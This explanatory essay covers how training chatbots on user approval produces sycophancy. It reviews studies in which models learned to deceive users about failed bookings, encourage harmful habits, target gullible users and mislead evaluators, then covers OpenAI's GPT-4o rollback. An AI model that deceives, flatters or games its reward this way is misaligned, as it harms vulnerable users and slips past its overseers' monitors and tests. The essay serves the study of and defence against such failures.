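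Williams and colleagues ran KTO in a loop. In each round, the current model talked to another language model, which played the user and rated its replies from 1 to 10. Of every 160 conversations, the researchers labeled the ten with the highest ratings thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest thumbs-down. They discarded the rest, trained on those 20 and started again with the updated model. They had first tried asking the simulated users for occasional thumbs ratings, but the language models were bad at following that instruction.

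### Four ways to please a user

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 128,000 opening prompts across four settings.

| Setting | Prompts | Why feedback misleads | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | The user wants permission for a bad habit | To encourage the habit |
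| Booking assistance | 12,800 | The user can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the trip |
| Action advice | 25,600 | A harmful choice feels good at first | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 12,800 | The user likes agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

One simulated user in the therapy setting was a pharmacist who wanted to sell medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Before training, almost none of the model's behaviour was problematic, apart from some of its action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

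The model learned to give harmful answers without being shown any. Its replies vary a little by chance, and if the slightly more indulgent ones get better ratings, training makes indulgence more common. The next round then includes replies that are even more indulgent. What the model learned in one setting could also carry over to another. After training on action advice, for example, it gave deceptive answers about bookings.

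### Why a model would single out a few people

Many people with a gambling problem would mark a chatbot down for encouraging it, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some users, called gameable, gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot's notes described them as gullible or dependent on its advice, and described the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their bad habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

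In a hypothetical case, honest answers please 70% of ordinary users but only 30% of gameable ones, while flattery pleases 50% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. A model would then win more approval by flattering only the gameable users than by treating everyone the same way.

| The chatbot's behaviour | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
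| Flatters everyone | 50% | 90% | 50.8% |
| Flatters only gameable users | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Flattering everyone would sharply lower the company's ratings, so it would fail an A/B test. Flattering only the gameable users raises approval by 1.2 points over honesty, which would show up as an improvement in a large enough test. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users.

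The model doesn't have to be certain whom it is talking to. If a user is gameable with probability *q*, flattery earns more approval on average when

0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above 25%. Since only 2% of users are gameable, the model needs a clue that is about 16 times as common among them as among ordinary users. If half of all users were gameable, it would do better to flatter by default and be honest only with people who seemed independent.

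A model can learn to target gameable users from clues that don't describe a weakness. In one version of the experiment, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to treat them differently on that basis alone. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Removing notes about people's personalities from a chatbot's memory may therefore not prevent targeting.

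The way the researchers chose training examples probably helped the model learn this strategy. If 2% of users are gameable, they account for about three of every 160 conversations. If all three get very high ratings, they fill three of the ten thumbs-up places, so 2% of users supply 30% of the approved examples. Real thumbs ratings could have a similar effect if users the chatbot has flattered are unusually likely to press the button.

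### Safety data and filters

The researchers then tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while preventing the harm. They first mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, which mark harmful answers as bad. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Targeting may partly explain why, since a model can fit the safety examples by behaving well in general and still behave harmfully towards users who show certain signs.

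They also had GPT‑4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. One version gave it a generic instruction, another gave it a written set of principles, and a third had it score harm on a five-point scale and removed anything above 2. A fourth kept the harmful conversations but labelled them thumbs-down. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This is harder to catch than a false confirmation, which a customer will eventually discover when she has no ticket, because a customer who has changed her mind may never suspect anything. The filter could see the failed booking, and its instructions warned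 that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to produce them. This can happen if users give higher ratings to the more harmful of the conversations that remain. Suppose the filter removes every conversation with a harm score above 2. The highest-rated conversations left are then those scoring just under 2, and training on them moves the model towards the limit. Some of its new replies will be over the limit, but the filter only discards them, so training never penalises the model for them. Cursor's discarded tool calls caused a similar problem. Labelling harmful conversations thumbs-down should fix this part of the problem, but only where the filter detects the harm.

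### Why standard tests missed the change

Companies normally test a model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on their trained models, and the scores often barely differed from the original model's. One of the sycophancy tests asks quiz questions and checks whether the model changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one. That has little to do with whether the model will tell a man who is trying to give up drugs to take some before work. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. The models trained with extra safety data looked safer on these tests but were still harmful in therapy conversations.

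Tests like these don't include the clues that trigger the behaviour. The developer can check conversations from the training itself, which outside testers don't have. Another model could recognise open encouragement of violence or theft in those conversations but often missed subtle steering.

The researchers also asked one model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and in one case it added that validating a drug user's beliefs would keep him coming back. This reasoning isn't reliable evidence of a plan, because the researchers had told the model to keep searching for its deepest motive, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. But a monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would miss many of these cases, because the reasoning mostly sounded caring.

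### How realistic the experiment was

The researchers built these scenarios to expose the problem. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience soon afterwards. The simulated users' instructions also specified what they wanted to hear. The experiment therefore shows that models learn harmful ways to please users when such ways exist, but not how often real people would reward them.

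Another limitation is that the model was trained almost entirely to win approval, whereas OpenAI and Meta have combined approval with other rewards. A separate reward for safety or accuracy would probably have reduced the most blatant harm, such as advice on stealing medicine, but it might do less to stop a chatbot from questioning someone's travel plans.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this, since 2% was enough. They also expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because they attribute it to the feedback rather than to KTO. In support of this, they got similar results with a simpler method that only imitates the best-rated conversations, and with other models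 of up to 27 billion parameters. But training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns.

They did not test real users, partly because repeatedly training a chatbot to encourage drug use and then giving it to people would be unethical. They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things came from some of the few companies known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests that such training may contribute to the harm, but those companies sell companionship, which may attract more vulnerable people however the chatbots are trained.

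### An experiment with human judges, and its flaws

For evidence from real people, the researchers pointed to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had published two months earlier. Its evaluators were hired and had no personal stake in the answers. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, who could also read the story, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

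The researchers trained two versions of the story model. One used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other used one based on human judgements of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
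|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Human error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Human error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. With the task-specific reward, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. The story models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

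Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original paper's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Carroll had also co-led the study of simulated users.) They found that the training software cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right even though it can't learn to be right.

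Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though unlike in the original it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but perhaps not everything that went wrong in the original. They tested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the part with human judges. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because human judges also work with limited information, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

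The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training with paid raters makes models misleading, but the finding that people approved more wrong answers after the training still stands. The flawed set-up also resembles some uses of a chatbot, such as a tenant asking about a law he can't check. If the reward comes from such users, it will also favour answers that sound right. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

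### Are larger models safer?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found evidence that larger models can be better at resisting this kind of training, but also that they can be better at exploiting it. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of the therapy, action-advice and political settings, with half the users gameable. Another model scored how harmful the replies were, and the researchers compared the scores for gameable users with those for the rest.

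In therapy talk, larger models tended to have smaller gaps. The rank correlation between size and gap was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap. But the correlation was +0.81 for action advice and +0.72 for political questions, so larger models tended to target gameable users more in those settings. Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the settings, including the chatbot's role and whether it had to infer who was gameable. The therapy chatbot had notes describing the user's character. In the other two settings, a model had to pick up hints from how a message was written, which larger models are probably better at.

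In therapy conversations, the larger models still earned high rewards because they found safer ways to please users, such as a warmer tone. The scenario thus allowed models to score well by behaving well, and a company could try to do the same by also rewarding tact.

The training method may also have helped. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the others. A model can learn a harmful reply this way only if it sometimes writes one. Each run used 600 prompts, about half of them from gameable users, so the model wrote about 1,500 answers to those users. If the original model gave a harmful reply once in 1,000 answers, training would start with only one or two examples to reinforce, compared with about 15 if the rate were one in 100. Eshuijs and colleagues found that this protection disappears when a model learns from answers it didn't write.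 That is a reason for caution about methods like Meta's, in which the next version of a character imitates the best answers from several models.

Most of the safety tests examined did not predict which models would become harmful. Scores on a sycophancy test were predictive for action advice, where models that were less sycophantic before training ended up with smaller gaps (a rank correlation of −0.87), but they predicted little in therapy talk.

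All 11 models were small and several years behind the commercial systems of 2026. The effect of size also changed direction between settings, so we can't confidently extend these results to much larger models. Most evidence from proprietary models concerns rewards other than approval. Eshuijs and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat in a company's real training tasks also behaved worse elsewhere, though more varied safety training helped. The clearest commercial case of training on user approval going wrong is still the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

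### Training for sales, votes and attention

A business may care more about whether people buy, vote or share than about whether they like an answer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write advertisements for real electronic products, campaign messages for real candidates or social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people each picked the message they preferred from a pair, and the model learned to imitate the winner. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

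The table shows the results for the second version. The winning percentages show how often the trained model beat the untrained one. The harm figures give the share of messages, before and after training, in which another model, GPT‑4o, found a problem.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales: comparisons won** | **50.5%** | **55.9%** |
| Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
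| **Elections: comparisons won** | **53.0%** | **54.9%** |
| Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media: comparisons won** | **57.5%** | **52.4%** |
| Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nearly every kind of harm increased, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. The simulated audience couldn't check such details, so the models faced no penalty for inventing them.

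The headline figures make the trade-off look more consistent than it was. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but there were no real sales. The 6.3% is how far Llama's share of wins rose above 50% under the first version of the training. The 14% comes from the second version and is a very small change, from about 23 misleading advertisements in 1,024 to about 27. GPT‑4o graded the advertisements three times, and in two of the three rounds it found the same number before and after training.

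The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, is much harder to dismiss. The results were similar each time GPT‑4o graded the posts. But Llama's disinformation fell in the same task while its share of wins rose, so competing for attention doesn't always make a model less truthful.

The results also depended on the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. A company that tests its training on only one simulated audience could easily miss a harm that a different audience would reward.

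Real people preferred the trained Llama's description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. However, they only chose between descriptions and could not return a case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences may know enough to punish false claims, which could reduce the harm.

OpenAI's training service rejected the researchers' attempt to train one of the company's models because the material concerned elections. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

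## How company targets decide which feedback counts

El and Zou chose what their models would compete for. In a company, managers make that choice when they give a product team a target, such as more returning users or fewer open support tickets.

Teams can each read their own evidence correctly and still miss a wrong answer, because their targets give them no reason to check it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how long he has to contest a parking fine. It gives him the wrong deadline, but he thanks it and returns the next day to ask about a recipe. A team with a retention target counts him as a returning user. A team with a target for closed tickets counts his question as solved because he didn't ask to speak to a person. A safety team looks for reports of dangerous answers and finds none.

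Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI hired a measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues didn't see why this mattered, because OpenAI had until then judged its work by whether researchers' demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The company therefore didn't see how many disturbing conversations people were having, even though users who returned every day for such conversations raised the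 return rate.

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful. But people may also return because they have become dependent on it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but the result still makes a high return rate poor evidence that users are doing well.

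### Paying for silence

Some businesses tie their prices to a target. Fin, a customer-service bot from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. A promotional article, Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, says Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer solved the problem. Fin's published billing rules also count an "assumed resolution", in which the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Twenty-four hours of silence is enough, and the rules state that Intercom bills even when a customer leaves out of frustration.

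Like the invented shop's count of closed conversations, this rule counts customers who gave up along with problems solved, so the shop would pay the bot's vendor more for the worse version. With version A, the vendor could bill for 600 solved problems and 150 customers who gave up, a total of 750 conversations, or $742.50. With version B, it could bill for 550 solved problems and 350 customers who gave up, a total of 900 conversations, or $891. The shop would pay $1.24 per solved problem with version A and $1.62 with version B.

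Fin's rules include a correction, because Intercom deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. If a share *r* of the customers who gave up did this, the vendor could bill for

600 + 150(1 − *r*) conversations with version A, and 550 + 350(1 − *r*) with version B.

Version B would still earn more unless *r* was above 75%. The deduction wouldn't apply to a customer who phoned the shop instead of returning to the conversation.

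Intercom doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person, or when Fin detects frustration and passes the conversation to one. That is fair to the business, but Intercom loses $0.99 whenever Fin correctly recognises that an otherwise silent customer is annoyed. Intercom does charge for handoffs that the business has planned. If a bank sets up a procedure for stolen cards that ends with a human agent, Intercom earns $0.99 when Fin completes it, so it has no financial reason to avoid that handoff. It earns nothing if Fin passes on the same customer under the bank's general escalation rules.

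These rules govern billing, and they aren't evidence that Intercom trains Fin to raise the count or tries to wear customers down. Charging per resolution is probably better than charging per message, which would reward long conversations whether or not they solved anything. The businesses that buy Fin can compare their bills with repeat calls and complaints, and Intercom would lose clients if many "resolved" customers phoned the next day. That comparison is less likely to catch customers who give up and shop elsewhere.

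### From a thumbs reward to a rollback

ChatGPT users' approval influenced both how OpenAI trained the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o and whether the company released it. Engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data, improvements to memory, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

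OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

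An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If thumbs get 40% of the total weight, the honest answer still leads by

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04.

Now suppose that better memory lets the model tailor its flattery to each user, so that the flattering answer's advantage in thumbs grows from 0.5 to 0.9. With no thumbs reward, this makes no difference to training. With one, the honest answer's lead becomes

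0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.12,

and training favours flattery. A team that tested either change by itself would have found the honest answer still ahead.

Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. These simpler accounts are compatible with the longer one, but to know how much each change contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it. The company's post-mortem doesn't report any such experiment.

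The offline tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But at OpenAI, experienced staff also talk to each model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific that warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and that it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. Either way, the people with the most practice at judging the model's manner had doubts about it before the launch.

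OpenAI decided to launch the update because the users who tried it had liked it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

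The late March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. After the rollback, hundreds of millions of people were therefore still using a sycophantic model, though a milder one.

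### Two failures

OpenAI made mistakes both in training the model and in deciding to launch it. It trained the model with a combination of rewards under which flattery could score well. Developers often produce bad versions and discard them, but OpenAI released this one because it relied on a test that was also likely to favor flattery.

The A/B test measured how much people liked the model. No launch test measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's own Model Spec already said that flattery "erodes trust". OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as a reward in training, and it counted them again in the A/B test as evidence of quality. Any flattery that training had added because people approved of it would therefore tend to raise the A/B results too.

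A launch test protects users much better when its weaknesses differ from those of the training method. Suppose training introduces a harmful habit in one update out of ten. If the test misses a tenth of those habits, for reasons unrelated to training, one update in 100 reaches the public with a harmful habit. If the test rewards exactly the same habits as training, it catches none of them, and one update in ten reaches the public with a harmful habit. OpenAI's tests were probably somewhere in between, since the company also ran offline evaluations, but those didn't measure sycophancy.

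OpenAI had some good reasons for its decision. Testers' impressions are subjective, and a company that let any one of them stop a launch would release very little. The A/B test also drew on many more people than the hands-on testing did. But OpenAI could have checked whether the testers' doubts were justified by having staff spend a few days grading conversations from the A/B test for flattery.

The public reaction doesn't prove that the A/B test mismeasured how much users liked the model, either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, but vocal users, like people who press thumbs-up, aren't a random sample. Someone may enjoy flattery in one answer and be annoyed by it after 20. Most people may also have kept liking the model until OpenAI withdrew it, in which case an even larger A/B test would have produced the same result with greater statistical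 confidence.

### Growth and the argument inside OpenAI

OpenAI had been training on users' preferences for some time before April 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. A longer version, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal.

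Early versions of GPT‑4o that OpenAI had trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but when OpenAI entered one anonymously on Chatbot Arena, it did far better than expected. The company kept using the method for later updates, although some employees warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

GPT‑4o also seemed to be good for business. An anonymous source who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that it produced a "wow" bump in daily users, but gave no figure. GPT‑4o also handled images and speech, so preference training may not explain the whole increase. The Arena result is better evidence of what preference training does, because results on the other tests improved so little.

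GPT‑5, which replaced GPT‑4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable. Many users found it cold, and after they protested, Altman brought GPT‑4o back for paying subscribers. In October, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, with Google gaining ground, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He said OpenAI should, for example, be at the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

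A spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming overly agreeable. OpenAI also said it had adjusted its training to stop user signals from having too much influence. The defence is plausible, because data that is harmful as a dominant reward can be useful as a minor one. Outsiders can't check it, since OpenAI doesn't publish how much weight it gives each signal.

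OpenAI may have made another decision that month because of the target. GPT‑5 had come with a router, software that sent difficult questions to slower models that reason before they answer. Altman said the router had raised the share of free users who used such models from under 1% to 7%. After four months, OpenAI removed it for free users and those on the cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a Wired report in which a source said that waiting for the slower models had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI said feedback showed that these users preferred the standard chat experience. The slower models also cost more to run, so saving money may have mattered as much as daily user numbers or feedback.

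The router also had a safety function, passing conversations with signs of distress to models better suited to them. OpenAI said its new fast model now did better on safety tests, which would make this less necessary. But the daily count falls at once when people leave because an answer takes two minutes, and it probably doesn't change when someone in distress gets a slightly worse reply.

### What OpenAI changed

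After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers and announce even subtle updates.

Testing is the area where OpenAI has made the most progress. In its system card for GPT‑5, the document that reports a model's safety tests, the company claimed to have significantly reduced sycophancy. The new default model did nearly three times better than GPT‑4o on an offline test. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. GPT‑4o was an easy model to beat, but measuring sycophancy in A/B tests was a real change in method. In April, the A/B test had shown only whether people liked the model.

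Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, mentions two studies from outside the company that support the claim of improvement. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT‑5.2 substantially safer than GPT‑4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT‑5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

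The promise to block launches is harder to assess because OpenAI never said how large a decline in performance would block one. In October 2025, the company introduced a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It reported that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65–80%. The next model, GPT‑5.1, did slightly worse than the October version on the offline test. Its faster variant, Instant, also did worse in preliminary measurements on real traffic, but OpenAI released it. The variant still did better than the one from August, so the company may have had good reason to accept a small decline.

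OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT‑5.5 Instant's declines on the emotional-reliance test were not statistically significant. That doesn't rule out a real decline, but this time staff also reviewed safety during online experiments and found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. A similar review of the GPT‑4o test might have caught the flattery. OpenAI has also become more open about small updates. It didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle, but a document on its August 2026 releases lists OpenAI's safety results for the May and June updates of GPT‑5.5 Instant separately.

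In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental-health tests measure whether an answer breaks the company's policy, when what matters most is whether it helps or harms the user. A reply that gives a grieving man only a helpline number could pass such a test without helping him. OpenAI has also promised to listen to its testers, but its system cards report mainly scores, so outsiders can't learn from them whether a tester's unease has since delayed a launch.

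In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. By August 2025 the company said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Altman's December memo is hard to reconcile with this, because visitors to Chatbot Arena choose between two answers within minutes and the site doesn't ask them later how the advice turned out.

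### Does flattery pay?

One view is that the commercial incentive rewards whatever people like today. The "wow" bump supports this, as does OpenAI's experience after it made ChatGPT less agreeable. According to The Information, growth slowed after the release of GPT‑5, and OpenAI's leaders told investors early in 2026 that it had recovered thanks to GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, which made the chatbot warmer. These events don't isolate the effect of warmth, because users had also complained that GPT‑5 was a smaller advance than they expected, and Google released popular products in the same months. But managers who believe that warmth brought users back will act on that belief whether or not it's true.

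OpenAI takes the opposite view, arguing that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more and will subscribe for the long term. On this view, flattery is bad business because people eventually stop trusting a product that always agrees with them. The speed of the April rollback supports this, as do the lawsuits that followed. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 over harm they attribute to GPT‑4o. Competitors can also profit from distrust. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* notes that Anthropic mocked sycophancy in its Super Bowl advertisements in February 2026, the same week OpenAI retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT.

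By then, OpenAI had little to gain from keeping GPT‑4o's admirers happy, because only 0.1% of users still chose the model. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people a day, while Sources estimated 800,000 from the total number of weekly users. The retirement shows that OpenAI was willing to upset a small, devoted group, but it doesn't show that the company would accept a noticeable fall in overall use.

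Sales figures don't settle the question. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI was struggling to keep subscribers. A loss of trust could explain this, but people also cancel over price or because they prefer a rival's model. The report also links the missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and business software, where buyers can more easily check whether the product works.

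Both incentives are probably real, but they take effect at different speeds. A manager with a goal for daily users by the end of December can see by the next morning whether a friendlier model has helped. Lawsuits take months, and the court may rule long after the manager has changed jobs. Flattery also causes distrust only if people notice it, which the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't seem to do. Companies may therefore lose business much more reliably when a chatbot praises soggy cereal than when it gently takes a customer's side against his wife.

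OpenAI's argument about trust is also strongest for subscribers, who decide every month whether ChatGPT is worth the money. Most people use it for free, and OpenAI has begun to earn money from them through advertising. OpenAI says that advertisements must be clearly labelled and useful, and that it must never make money without adding value. But free users don't have to decide whether the product is worth paying for, and the more often they come back, the more advertisements the company can show them.

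## Safeguards in training, release and law

Free users have no subscription to cancel, so a company needs other ways to find out whether its chatbot serves them well. It can check conversations that nobody rated, or ask users for their opinion again later. It can also limit how much user approval shapes the model, or let someone outside the product team stop a release.

### Limiting what approval can change

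Meta limited the influence of hearts by giving them little weight in training. Han and colleagues chose the weight by trial and error, training a full model for each weight they tried. One run took one to two days on 256 high-end processors, or about 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours, before any test on users.

A small weight can still have a large effect, because influence also depends on how much the scores differ between answers. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and approval has 0.1. If one answer is 0.2 points more helpful and the other scores 2 points higher for approval, then

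0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, but 0.1 × 2 = 0.20,

and approval wins. Developers can prevent this by putting all the rewards on a common scale, but that doesn't help when the other rewards are indifferent. If two comments on a business plan are equally correct, safe and clear, and one also praises the plan, approval decides between them at any weight above zero.

A penalty for drifting from an earlier model addresses a different fault, which is that reward models become unreliable on answers unlike the ones they learned from. Training then maximises

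reward − β × *D*,

where *D* is the KL divergence from the earlier model and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β also holds back improvements, because the penalty treats a better answer like any other change.

Average drift can also be small when a serious change affects few people. If a model raises the chance of a flattering reply from 1% to 90%, but only for 2% of users, *D* is 3.8 in those conversations and 0.076 on average. If it instead raises the share of cheerful replies from 50% to 70% for everyone, the average is 0.082. A developer who watches only the average would therefore see less drift from the flattery than from the cheerfulness. The penalty still applies within the 2% of conversations, so a large enough β would limit the flattery.

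The earlier model that drift is measured against may also change during training. Nie and colleagues measured drift in Meta's AI characters from a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints. Penalizing this kind of drift limits how fast a model changes more than how far it eventually moves from where it started.

### Using more than one judge

A second reward model can help detect when a language model has learned to raise its score on the first in ways that don't work on other reward models. Meta used one reward model's scores to guide reinforcement learning and added a second to evaluate the trained model. Both reward models had learned from the same set of annotators' choices, so they probably shared any preference that most annotators had.

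Extra reward models also need suitable data. Han and colleagues found it important to give each model separate prompts of the kind it was trained to score, which makes its scores more reliable. But the helpfulness model may then never score the answers in which the assistant is learning to say goodbye too early.

Nie and colleagues also counted surface features, such as length, emojis and stock phrases, in the answers that annotators preferred and those they rejected. When preferred answers contain many more emojis, the reward model may learn to reward emojis instead of quality. The team filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, which reduced the training data. Han and colleagues made sure that length had little effect on their Love model's scores, and average length changed by no more than 2%. These checks work only for features that somebody has thought to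 count, and excessive agreement is harder to count than emojis.

Williams and colleagues found that standard tests can miss a model that behaves badly only with certain users. A company should therefore also test its model on the tasks and users that supplied the feedback. Meta did part of this by generating new answers to prompts from real traffic that it had kept out of the training data. It then used rules or another language model to check the answers for faults such as needless refusals and preachiness.

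A stricter test would change one detail about the user and keep the request the same. The developer could ask the chatbot 500 questions about stopping a medicine, each once with a note that the user makes up his own mind and once with a note that he relies on the chatbot. If the medical advice changes, the developer should find out why. Writing good pairs takes time, and the test misses the effect of any detail that nobody thought to vary.

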